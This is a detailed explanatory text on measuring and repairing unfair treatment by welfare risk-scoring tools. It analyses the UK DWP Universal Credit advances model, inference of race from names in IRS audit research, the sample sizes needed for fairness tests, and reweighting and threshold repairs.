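The conflict can also disappear when the outcome is an amount. In Elzayn and Goldin's example, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tool's only information is whether a person is in the lower or upper half, so it gives scores of 0.25 and 0.75. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half, outcomes are distributed the same way in both groups. The scores satisfy both calibration and equal average scores exactly, even though they are imperfect predictions and the groups have different outcomes overall. Real data will rarely meet these conditions, but a hardship fund that predicts how much help people need should not assume that the theorems about yes-or-no outcomes apply.

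### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure should depend on what happens to people who are flagged. If they face an intrusive check, wrongful flags do most of the harm, so the false positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong matter most. If they are offered help, most of the harm comes from missing people who need it, so the false negative rate matters most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of COMPAS, whose higher false positive rate for Black people seems unfair if a high-risk rating leads to prison, but not if it leads to useful services. Wrongful flags still do harm when help is scarce, because they take places from people who need them.

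Chouldechova shows that, among people who did nothing wrong, the difference in average penalty between two groups is the difference in their false positive rates times the extra penalty for being flagged. If a check suspends payments for 20 days, honest claimants with irregular pay lose 3 days of payments on average, and those with steady pay lose 1.3. A claimants' panel can probably discuss days without income more easily than percentages.

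The other measures are still useful. If staff treat a flag as evidence, unequal precision makes a flag weaker evidence against one group. Equal flag rates are most relevant when an organisation wants to share an opportunity proportionally between groups. In US hiring, for example, the four-fifths rule compares groups' selection rates. A difference in flag rates is also a useful warning when nobody trusts the recorded outcomes.

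Philosophers disagree about which measure, if any, defines fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden argues that, of the statistical measures, fairness requires only calibration within groups. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) prefers the ratio of wrongful flags to missed cases, and treats a difference between groups as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it. In the benefits example, this ratio is 1.5 for both groups, so it would raise no suspicion, even though the false positive rates differ by a factor of 2.25. An organisation should publish several measures, including those it decided not to equalise, because a single measure can hide the trade-off (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026).

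### When a flag brings both help and suspicion

Suppose a family agency visits the families its model flags. The caseworker can arrange childcare and help with rent, but must also report signs of neglect, and a report can lead to a child's removal. As in the benefits example, 20% of the 1,000 poor families and 10% of the 1,000 better-off families are in serious difficulty.

The tool misses 40% of the families in difficulty in each group, so it treats the groups equally if a visit counts as help. But among families who are managing well, poor ones get an unnecessary visit 2.25 times as often as better-off ones, so the tool treats poor families worse if a visit counts as an intrusion.

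If the agency lowered the threshold for poor families, it might make 100 more visits, 30 to families in difficulty and 70 to others. The false negative rate for poor families would fall from 40% to 25%, and their false positive rate would rise from 15% to about 24%. The change would be worth making only if reaching a family in difficulty does at least 2.3 times (70/30) as much good as an unnecessary visit does harm. The relevant precision is 30%, the share of the extra visits that reach families in difficulty. The tool's average precision across all visits is higher, so using it would make lowering the threshold look better than it is.

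Caseworkers and families may disagree widely about how much harm a visit does, so the agency should ask families who have had one. It would be better still if a flag led only to an offer of help that families are free to refuse, and an investigation required separate evidence. The agency could then judge the offers by how many families in need they miss, and the investigations by how many are wrongful. Where the law requires every visitor to report neglect, the agency can't fully separate help from investigation, so it should set limits on both error rates.

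### Base rates that institutions produce

All of these measures except the flag rate rely on recorded outcomes, which may be biased. Suppose both groups of claimants really have a base rate of 10%, but staff record harmless slips by people with irregular pay as errors and let others correct theirs. Half of the 200 recorded errors in the irregular-pay group are then spurious. If the tool finds genuine and spurious errors equally often, only 60 of its 240 flags in that group are right. Precision for that group is then 25%, but an audit that used the office's own records would find 50% for both groups. The group's false positive rate is 20% (180 of 900), three times the rate for steady pay.

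Chouldechova raises this problem about her own analysis. COMPAS data record who was caught, and she cites statistics showing that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that practitioners often switch to outcomes that are less open to bias, such as arrests for violent crimes instead of minor ones. Similarly, a benefits office might count only overpayments that exceed a certain sum and are confirmed after any appeal. Making the base rates equal in the data is less reliable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a study in which this made hiring data look fair on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from experiments with employers.

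A correctly recorded base rate can still result from injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination contributes to differences in reoffending, but consider it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for identifying those differences accurately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hellman replies that acting on such a difference can compound the original injustice. She treats this as a moral reason against acting on it, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

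Both positions seem compatible with looking beyond the model. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) argues that reformers should move from formal to substantive fairness, which means looking at more than the mathematical definitions. In the benefits example, people with irregular pay make more errors because the office's reporting rules assume a steady wage. If the office took income figures directly from employers, the two base rates might converge, and most of the conflict between the measures would then disappear.

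### People who belong to more than one group

Equal averages can hide what is often called an intersectional disadvantage, which affects only people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose a tool's false positive rate is 25% for migrant women and for men born in the country, and 5% for migrant men and for women born in the country. With equal numbers of honest people in each group, the rate is 15% for women, men, migrants and non-migrants alike. An audit that checked gender and migration background separately would find no difference in this rate, although the tool wrongly flags honest migrant women five times as often as honest migrant men.

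Testing every combination of traits is not realistic, because each added trait multiplies the number of groups, and they soon become too small for reliable rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lily Hu also argues that only a perfectly accurate tool could be calibrated for every group a person belongs to. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) adds that the problem also concerns the choice of measures, and extends the impossibility results to any finite checklist of criteria. Before seeing the results, a deployer should therefore choose the combinations it has a specific reason to worry about. In Rotterdam, the language requirement and the questions about family life were good reasons to look at migrant mothers.

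### Individual and causal fairness

A claimant may care less about group averages than about why the office investigated her and not a neighbour in nearly the same circumstances. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a tool to treat similar people similarly. In its usual form, the difference between two people's results may not exceed the distance between them on a scale defined for the task. The hardest part is choosing that scale, because if it counts a language test as relevant, two equally honest claimants can be far apart on it and the tool is allowed to treat them differently.

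Causal fairness concerns whether someone's group made a difference to the result. The annotated bibliography *Algorithmic fairness* describes how Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) connect this to the law. Treating someone worse because of a trait corresponds to a direct path from the trait to the outcome, while a neutral rule with unequal effects can work through an indirect path. Reporters tested a direct path when they switched the gender in Pepita Ceelie's record. The same test would miss an indirect path, such as one where migration affects what is recorded about someone's language, which in turn raises their score.

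Critics doubt that anyone can change a person's race or sex and keep everything else the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example of a hiring tool that favours people who studied mathematics. If society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, they argue, having studied it is part of what it is to be a man, so a comparison that holds mathematical study fixed removes some of what it was meant to measure. Naftali Weinberger replies that researchers can still study the signals of a trait, such as a name. Studying signals is enough for many tests, but it limits what they show.

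Ferrara proposes a check for whether a tool reaches its scores differently for different groups, which doesn't require imagining a different person. An auditor calculates how much each input contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to predict people's group from these contributions alone. If it predicts better than chance, the contributions differ between groups, even when the average results match. That should prompt questions, though some of the differences may have a legitimate explanation.

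### Comparing total harm

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue against equalising error rates. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. That threshold is *h*/(*b* + *h*), where *b* is again the good a correct flag does and *h* is the harm of a wrong one. Groups with different spreads of risk will then have different error rates, even though the standard is the same.

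The paper uses the COMPAS data to illustrate the harm of forcing false positive rates to match. Suppose society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a risk threshold of 25%. To equalise false positive rates, a court would have to lower the threshold to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for Black defendants. (The paper's text swaps the two groups' figures, but its explanation makes the correct direction clear.) The court would then detain some white defendants below the original threshold and release some Black defendants above it, whose likely victims are mostly from their own communities. Making the predictions for Black defendants less accurate can also equalise the rates. They matched when the AUC for those predictions fell from 0.76 to 0.57, which is barely better than chance.

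A false positive rate can also improve without helping anyone. If the benefits office starts scoring another 800 honest, low-risk people with irregular pay and flags none of them, that group's rate falls from 15% to 7.5%, but the same 120 people are still wrongly checked.

This is a good reason to compare the harm itself, but the same error may harm one group more than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Long argues that fairness can then require different thresholds. Suppose a wrongful check does 1 unit of harm to a household with steady pay and 3 units to one with irregular pay, which has no savings to live on when payments stop. The harm from wrongful checks is then 60 units in the first group and 360 in the second. If the office kept paying people during checks and this reduced the harm to 1 unit per household, the 360 would fall to 120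 without any change to the model.

Even then, the office must decide how to compare the totals. Suppose a better model cuts them from 360 and 60 to 200 and 20. Both groups benefit and the difference narrows from 300 to 180, but the disparity ratio rises from 6 to 10. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) measures fairness by such ratios, while noting that differences are more common. A deployer that reports only the ratio might reject a change that helps the worse-off group most.

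Total harm also has weaknesses as a measure, because it depends on prices that people will dispute and on outcomes that may be wrongly recorded. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves say that one threshold isn't right in every case, for instance when a decision has wider effects on a community. Minimising total harm can also justify placing nearly all of it on a small group. An office can guard against this by setting a maximum false positive rate for every group and then minimising total harm within those limits.

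## How can a tool be tested when group data are missing or groups are small?

Most measures of unequal treatment need counts for each group, which many organisations don't have. Some never recorded who belongs to which group, and others serve only a few dozen members of a group. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) faced both problems when it tested the model that checks requests for Universal Credit advances.

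### One protected characteristic out of nine

New Universal Credit claimants wait several weeks for their first payment, but can ask for a repayable advance in the meantime. Since May 2022 a model has scored these requests for fraud risk, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Requests that score above a threshold go to a caseworker, and the Department for Work and Pensions holds back the money until the caseworker decides. The caseworker doesn't see the score or know that the model referred the request.

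DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses how fairly the model worked in the year to March 2025. Claimants can answer optional equality questions, but DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people gave an answer other than "prefer not to say". Too few of the people the model rated high-risk gave such an answer. DWP therefore tested only one of the nine protected characteristics, age, which it knows from dates of birth. It could not test race, sex or disability, or any combination of protected characteristics.

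DWP added comparisons from its own records by nationality, by whether the claimant reported an illness, and by whether a couple or a single person was claiming. It warned against treating any of these as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, and wrote that nationality is not a protected characteristic. This appears to conflict with section 9 of the Equality Act, which defines race as including nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis from February 2024 that found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The 2025 assessment seems to make much the same comparisons under more cautious labels.

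The 70% rule guards against a real problem, which is that people who answer may differ from people who don't. If a share *r* of a group answers, then using only their answers gives a flag rate that is wrong by

(1 − *r*) × (flag rate of people who answered − flag rate of people who didn't)

Suppose 70% of a group answers, and the model flags 5% of those who answer and 15% of those who don't. The group's true flag rate is 8%, so the rate among those who answer is 3 points too low. If only 60% answer, it is 4 points too low. The error grows gradually as the response rate falls, with no threshold at 70%. If the two flag rates are about the same, even a 40% response rate could be good enough.

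DWP could partly check this, because it knows for every request whether the claimant answered and whether the model flagged it. It could then have published the incomplete results with a range. Caution is reasonable because someone using a stolen identity is likely to skip optional questions, so answers may be missing mainly from fraudulent requests. But an honest migrant who distrusts the department may skip them too, and publishing nothing leaves that person's treatment unexamined.

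### From ratios to wrongful checks

DWP divided each group's rate by the largest group's rate and called the result a relative likelihood, which is another name for a disparity ratio. It did this for the flag rate and for precision, counting a referral as correct if the caseworker refused the advance. It called a ratio "notable" if it was below 0.80 or above 1.25.

The band comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US federal hiring guidelines from 1978. Under that rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The upper limit of 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8, so the result is the same whichever group's rate is the numerator.

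The two middle columns below show DWP's results. DWP doesn't publish the level of precision in the comparison group, so the last two columns are calculated from those results using two assumed levels.

| Group (comparison group) | Flag rate ratio | Precision ratio | Ratio of wrongly flagged shares, if comparison precision is 10% | The same, if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.28 | 2.34 |
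| Age 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| Age 25–34 (35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Age 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Age 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2.93 | 3.98 |
| Age 66 and over (35–44) | 49.24 | 0.23 | 53 | 87 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.46 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

The wrongly flagged share of a group is its flag rate times the share of its flags that are wrong. If *F* is the flag rate ratio, *P* the precision ratio and *q* the comparison group's precision, then

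ratio of wrongly flagged shares = *F* × (1 − *Pq*)/(1 − *q*)

When precision is equal, *P* is 1, the fraction cancels, and the ratio is simply *F*. When *P* is below 1, the fraction is above 1 and the ratio is larger than *F*. So with a precision ratio of 0.97, the model wrongly flagged at least 2.27 times as large a share of non-UK nationals as of UK nationals. (DWP found that 0.97 was not reliably different from 1, so the long-run figure could be slightly lower.)

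This doesn't prove that the model's referrals of non-UK nationals are poorly targeted. Per thousand requests, caseworkers also refused about 2.2 times as many flagged requests from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals (2.27 × 0.97), and an accurate model would produce this pattern if fraud were that much more common in requests from non-UK nationals. DWP points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a false claim may only appear to come from a migrant. But an honest applicant whose papers are abroad may fail to convince a caseworker, and the refusal then counts as a correct referral. Whichever explanation is right, honest non-UK nationals face more than twice as many checks as honest UK nationals.

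The evidence of a fault is stronger for older claimants, because the model flags them more often and its flags are correct less often. DWP conceded that the model was not working as well as expected for them and promised to retrain it. The model also uses age as an input. The National Audit Office reports that age is the only protected characteristic it uses, on the grounds that age can affect the size of the advance.

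DWP treated the result for couples as good because both ratios were below 1, meaning that the model flagged couples less often and was right about them less often. That test is too weak because, by the formula above, couples are more likely than single people to be wrongly flagged if more than about 21% of the flags for single claimants are correct. DWP could show whether this is the case by publishing the share of each group that was wrongly flagged.

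The same tool can pass or fail the four-fifths test depending on which outcome the tester counts. If it flags 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio of flag rates is 2, far outside the band, but the ratio of the shares left alone, 98% and 99%, is 0.99, which is inside it. A tool can also pass with flag rates of 40% and 33%, a ratio of 1.21, although the gap is seven people in every hundred. A deployer should publish the rates alongside the ratios.

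One of DWP's ratios puts an upper limit on the missing flag rates. No group's rate can exceed 100%, so the rate for people aged 35 to 44 can be at most 100% divided by 49.24, or about 2%. The other age ratios imply that the model flagged fewer than 6% of all requests. The disparities are large in relative terms, but most claimants in every group except the over-66s were never flagged.

### The control sample

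DWP also sends caseworkers a random selection of requests that the model rated low-risk, mixed with high-risk ones and without any score. This is probably the best feature of the arrangement, because it produces outcomes for people the model would not have referred and prevents caseworkers from simply confirming the model's rating.

DWP combined random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions" and found that caseworkers refused the requests flagged by the model 2.9 times as often as those in the combined sample. If half of the sample were high-risk, its refusal rate would be at least half the rate for high-risk requests, even if caseworkers refused no low-risk ones. The ratio then couldn't exceed 2, apart from sampling error. So DWP must either have sampled the same fraction of each kind or reweighted the results afterwards. Either way, the comparison is with an ordinary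 random selection of requests.

On that reading, the model catches at most about 17% of the requests that caseworkers would refuse, because it flags fewer than 6% of all requests and those it flags are 2.9 times as likely to be refused as randomly selected ones (6% × 2.9 ≈ 17%). Other fraud checks may catch some of the rest.

DWP has published only the overall figure of 2.9 from this sample, with no base rates or missed cases by group. Schofield (2025) writes in a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact share of advance requests that are fraudulent. If the control sample is too small to measure that share, it is certainly too small for comparisons by nationality and age, and DWP should enlarge it.

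### The department's defence and its critics

DWP concluded that there was "minimal concern" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. A person always makes the decision. Requests that the model flagged and a caseworker then approved had a median delay of one day, the same as for other fraud checks. A refusal doesn't stop someone from applying for another advance.

The alternative to the model could also burden more people. According to DWP's transparency record of December 2025, all claimants once had to attend a face-to-face appointment before getting an advance. If a few per cent now have to produce extra evidence, most poor claimants, including most migrants, are better off than before.

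The human decision protects people from a wrongful refusal, but not from the check itself. As the National Audit Office notes, people who are referred have to find and provide more evidence, and this burden falls disproportionately on groups that the model over-refers. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. Up to half of the approved claimants could have waited longer than a day, some much longer, and people asking for an advance usually have bills to pay. The delay for the slowest tenth in each group would be more informative.

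The benefits are modest. The National Audit Office puts the savings at £4.4 million over three years and says DWP has no estimate of what the model cost. Schofield reports that caseworkers rejected about 7,000 requests over three years after the model flagged them. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, questions whether the tool is proportionate, given the figures. Proportionality would be easier to judge if DWP published the model's precision, because outsiders cannot otherwise work out how many honest people DWP checked for each rejected request.

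Amnesty International, quoted by Trendall, argues that DWP "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination" while using this limitation as an excuse. The charge is fair for the untested characteristics, because the duty to look into bias still applies when data are missing. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* estimates that the model scored about a million people in a year, and demands a halt to any tool with unexplained bias. But a halt could bring back checks for everyone, so it may be better to demand a deadline for explaining the disparities.

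The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model in August 2026. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that classified information from DWP assured the IMA that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". The IMA concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. That assurance alone doesn't support the conclusion, because other inputs can carry information about nationality, and the 2.27 describes the model's results, whatever its inputs were. The conclusion could still be right if EU citizens fare better than other non-UK nationals, or if retraining has closed the gap, but the IMA published no figures for either.

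According to Trendall, details of the retraining were to appear in an "effectiveness assessment". DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published by MPs in September, is about that assessment. A gain in effectiveness would not show that the model had become fairer, so the figures to compare with the 2025 results are the flag rate and precision ratios for each group. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, draws on six examples from across DWP. Its overall conclusion is about how DWP tries out new ideas and shares what it learns, and makes no finding on the advances model. The same data gaps could affect the model DWP is now testing to select Universal Credit reviews.

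### Asking people, or asking someone who already knows

A voluntary survey is the most respectful way to collect missing group data, because people say for themselves which group they belong to. An office could randomly sample 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged people and focus on reaching them, by phone and in their own language, instead of adding an optional form to every application. The answers of people it reaches only on the third attempt also give some idea of those it never reaches.

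A claimant who is asked about ethnicity while waiting for money has good reason to wonder how the answer will be used. People may answer more freely if an independent body surveys them after the decision and never passes individual answers back.

Another way is to link the tool's results to records that already show each person's group, as the Dutch statistics office did for the student finance agency DUO. An organisation can arrange this through a trusted third party, such as a statistics office or a university. It sends the third party a file with each person's coded identifier, whether the tool flagged them, and the outcome. The third party adds each person's group from its own records and returns only totals, leaving out any so small that they would identify someone. This prevents the organisation from learning any individual's ethnicity and whoever supplied the group data from learning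 who was flagged.

The main weakness of linking records is that it can miss people whose names are spelled in different ways or who have no national identification number, and these people are disproportionately migrants. The third party should therefore report the share of flagged people and the share of unflagged people it could not match. The records may also be out of date or use categories designed for another purpose. For example, a register of country of birth doesn't show whether a citizen's grandparents were migrants.

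Linking data needs a legal basis and must comply with the restrictions on sensitive data. A small charity will rarely have access to a statistics office, but it could ask an umbrella body to run one survey for several members.

### Inferring group from name and address

When neither route is open, a tester can estimate the probability that a person belongs to a group. The best-known example concerns low-income taxpayers in the United States. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it from first names, surnames and neighbourhoods. The method combines three sources:

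P(Black | name and place) ∝ P(Black | surname) × P(first name | Black) × P(place | Black)

Dividing the product for one racial group by the sum of the products for all racial groups gives a probability. The formula assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only roughly true.

The harder problem is how to use the probabilities of group membership. Suppose a tool flags 18% of people in Northside and 12% in Southside, two districts of equal size. A minority makes up 80% of Northside and 20% of Southside, and the tester knows nothing else about who belongs to it.

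Suppose 80% of Northside's residents and 20% of Southside's belong to a minority, and the tool flags 18% of people in Northside and 12% in Southside. One method counts each Northside resident as 0.8 of a member and 0.2 of a non-member, and each Southside resident as 0.2 of a member and 0.8 of a non-member. The estimated flag rates are then 16.8% for members (0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 12) and 13.2% for others, a gap of 3.6 points. The other method fits a line through the two areas. Northside's minority share is 60 points higher than Southside's and its flag rate is 6 points higher, so on that line the flag rate rises by 10 points as the minority share goes from 0% to 100%.

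Either answer could be correct. If the tool treats everyone within a district alike, the true gap is 3.6 points. If it flags 20% of members and 10% of others in both districts, the true gap is 10 points, and the district totals are the same. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues prove that the true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. Among people with the same estimated probability, members must be flagged at least as often as others. Within each group, people with a higher estimated probability must be flagged at least as often as those with a lower one. They checked whether these conditions were plausible using tax records linked to voter registrations in North Carolina, where voters state their race.

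They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The range reflects the two methods, not just chance. The disparity came mainly from a gap among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the wages of low-paid workers. In simulations, selecting the claimants who had underreported the most tax did not lead to more audits of Black claimants, but selecting for wrongly claimed credits tended to. As with the US health tool, a large part of the problem was the choice of target. In May 2023 the head of the IRS told senators that the agency's initial research supported the finding of a racial disparity.

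So inference can reveal a large disparity, even when it is too uncertain to measure one exactly. It would be much less useful for deciding whether a ratio is 1.1 or 1.3. It also depends on reference tables of names and places. An aid agency in a refugee camp may have no such table for Dinka or Somali names, and its clients' addresses are nearly all the same.

Inference raises serious ethical objections. It assigns people, without their consent, a race or religion they never stated and may reject. It works worst for people of mixed heritage, people who changed their surname on marriage, and members of a minority who live outside its usual neighbourhoods. A file of probable Muslims or migrants could also do great harm if a later government or an armed group obtained it.

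These objections apply much more strongly to labelling individuals than to estimating totals. An organisation that uses inference should have a separate team or a third party calculate the probabilities. It should forbid their use in any decision about a person, delete them after the test, and publish the range of possible error. Before starting, it should ask representatives of the groups concerned whether they agree to this. If they would rather leave a disparity unmeasured than have anyone compile such a file, that is a good reason not to compile it.

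### How many people a test needs

Even perfect group data don't help much if the group is small. Suppose a tool's true false positive rate is 15% in one group and 10% in another. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that the test would detect the gap four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

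Here 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.15 and 0.10, *n* is 7.84 × 0.2175/0.0025, or about 680 per group. All of them must be people for whom the outcome isn't true, such as honest claimants. If one claim in five contains an error, the office needs about 850 random checks per group to find 680 honest people. Halving the gap, to 12.5% against 10%, raises the number of honest people needed to about 2,500 per group.

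Many charities have fewer than 680 clients. They can still report a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in, say, 95% of tests. If a tool wrongly flags 6 of 40 honest Somali-speaking claimants, the observed rate is 15%, but the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 29%. If it also wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 other honest claimants, the disparity ratio is 1.5, with an interval from about 0.7 to 3.2. The tool may be wrongly flagging both groups at the same rate, or it may be wrongly flagging Somali speakers three times as often.

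Many reports would summarise that result as "no significant difference", which sounds much more reassuring than the result is. DWP calculated confidence intervals but published only whether each difference was significant, so readers can't see how large the difference in precision for non-UK nationals might be.

A test with no failures has the same problem. If a tool's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so 30 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 10%. The aid agency in Kakuma set a limit of 3% for wrongly discouraging answers in each language. To be reasonably confident of meeting that limit in Dinka, it would need about 100 questions with no such answers, or about 160 with one. The questions must also be typical of what residents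 ask, because a hundred versions of the same easy question provide little more evidence than one.

An organisation can launch a tool only if the upper end of the interval for its error rate is below a set limit, rather than launching unless a test proves a disparity. The tool with 6 wrongful flags in 40 would fail a limit of 20%, because a rate of 29% remains possible. This gives the deployer a reason to collect more data, whereas under the usual test it benefits from collecting less. The rule could also keep a useful tool from a small group indefinitely, so it makes most sense for tools whose errors are hard to undo.

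### Many groups at once

A statistically significant difference can still be due to chance. At the usual 5% level, one comparison in twenty will look significant even if the tool treats everyone alike. A team that makes 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. DWP therefore goes too far when it tells readers that a significant difference is "a real difference rather than being solely due to chance".

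The simplest way to limit false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a result counts only if chance alone would produce it less than 0.25% of the time. Detecting a difference between 15% and 10% then takes a larger sample, about 1,300 people per group, so the correction will also hide real harm in small groups. A less strict method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences, which suits a first search for problems.

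The sensible compromise for a deployer is probably to apply the strict correction only to the two or three comparisons that could trigger its stopping rule, and to treat every other difference as a lead to follow up with fresh data.

### Pooling

Organisations can also gather more cases by combining years or sharing results with others that use the same tool. Five charities with 140 honest Somali-speaking clients each would have 700 between them. This works only if they use the same version and threshold and the tool behaves similarly in each place.

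Combining different groups is riskier. If a chatbot makes 1 error in 100 answers in one minority language and 9 in 100 in another, a combined "other languages" category has an error rate of 5%, which describes neither language. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each group's rate part of the way towards the overall rate, and moves small groups' rates furthest. In a simple version, the group's own rate gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the group's size and *k* is larger when groups usually resemble each other. With *k* = 60 and an overall rate of 10%, the rate for the 40 Somali speakers moves from 15% to 12%. The rate for a group of 10 people with 3 wrongful flags moves from 30% to about 13%.

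These estimates are usually closer to the truth across many groups taken together. But if the tool really fails three in ten members of that last group, partial pooling will nearly hide the problem, so testers should show the raw counts next to the adjusted rates.

The most direct solution is to check more members of the small group, but this burdens people whom nobody suspects. To learn how often a fraud tool wrongly flags Somali speakers, the office has to examine some who are not under suspicion. It can limit the burden by checking its own records before it contacts anyone, and by continuing to pay people during the checks.

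### When the numbers run out

When a group has only a dozen people, the organisation can read every file. In a case review, two experienced caseworkers who don't know the tool's output each decide what should have happened to each person, then compare their decisions with the tool's. They should read both flagged and unflagged cases, and some similar cases from the majority. Where possible, someone should also ask the clients, since the file won't show, for example, that a man missed his appointment because the letter was in English.

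Reviewers are looking for the cause of a failure, and a single case can reveal it. If a form requires two surnames and a client has only one name, they don't need a large sample to know that the form will fail for other people with one name. They can test the explanation by changing the client's name and running the case again.

DWP's oldest claimants would be good candidates for a review of individual files. People aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the requests it analysed, and DWP urged caution about their result because of the small sample. But the difference was statistically significant, and a ratio of 49 is unlikely to be due to chance. People of that age can get Universal Credit only through a partner or after moving from the older tax credits, so the model may be treating unusual but legitimate claims as suspicious. If so, reading a few dozen files would probably show it.

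Case review can't supply a rate, and reviewers may share the assumptions that shaped the tool's training data. If both caseworkers think a missing payslip is suspicious, they will agree with each other and with the model's output on cleaners who are paid in cash. At least one reviewer should come from outside the office, preferably someone who advises claimants and knows how people without payslips prove what they earn.

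## Can a biased model be repaired before launch?

When a test finds a disparity, developers can try to repair the model before abandoning it. They can change the data, the training or how they turn scores into decisions. Each repair depends on an assumption about where the bias came from. A repair that works on old records can also fail on new applicants, as happened in Amsterdam, which tried harder than most cities to build a fair welfare model.

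### Changing the data

*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), by the City of Amsterdam, advises developers to collect more cases from groups that are underrepresented in the data. This suits a gap like the one in Rotterdam, where the training data contained 52 people under 27 instead of about 880. An easier method, oversampling, copies cases the developer already has. Using each of those 52 people 17 times would give young people their proper share, but the model would learn nothing new about them, and any odd case would count 17 times. The handbook allows such changes only in the training data. Rebalanced test data would not match the real population.

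More data can't correct a bad target. Changing the target is often the most effective repair, and the manufacturer of the US health tool reduced the tool's measured bias by 84% this way. When no single record captures what matters, the handbook suggests combining several measures into one target. But somebody has to collect data on the better outcome, which can take years.

Reweighting keeps the same cases and the same target but makes some cases count more than others in training. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is

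weight = P(group) × P(outcome)/P(group and outcome)

*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to records of young job seekers in Vienna. The table scales the study's training data to 1,000 people. "Found work" means at least 90 days of employment within seven months.

| | Actual number | Number if gender made no difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
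| Women who found work | 162 | 137 | 0.85 |
| Women who did not | 241 | 266 | 1.10 |
| Men who found work | 177 | 203 | 1.15 |
| Men who did not | 420 | 394 | 0.94 |

In the raw data, 40% of women and 30% of men found work. Weighting leaves the individual records unchanged but brings the figure to 34% for both groups, so a model is less likely to associate gender with success. The method removes the whole difference between the groups, which makes sense if prejudiced records caused it and much less sense if the difference is real.

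### Changing the training or the decisions

A developer can also build fairness into the training itself. Normally, training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A fairness constraint narrows the search:

minimise the prediction error, subject to |Cov(*g*, *d*)| ≤ ε

Here *g* is a person's group, *d* is how far the model places that person above or below the decision boundary, and Cov is the covariance of *g* and *d*, which is zero when the two groups have the same average *d*. A smaller ε forces those averages closer together and usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

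Setting a separate threshold for each group is the most direct repair, because it needs no retraining. A developer can adjust the thresholds until the groups' error rates match. But the tool then needs data on each person's group to make a decision, and two people with the same score can get different results because of their sex or origin.

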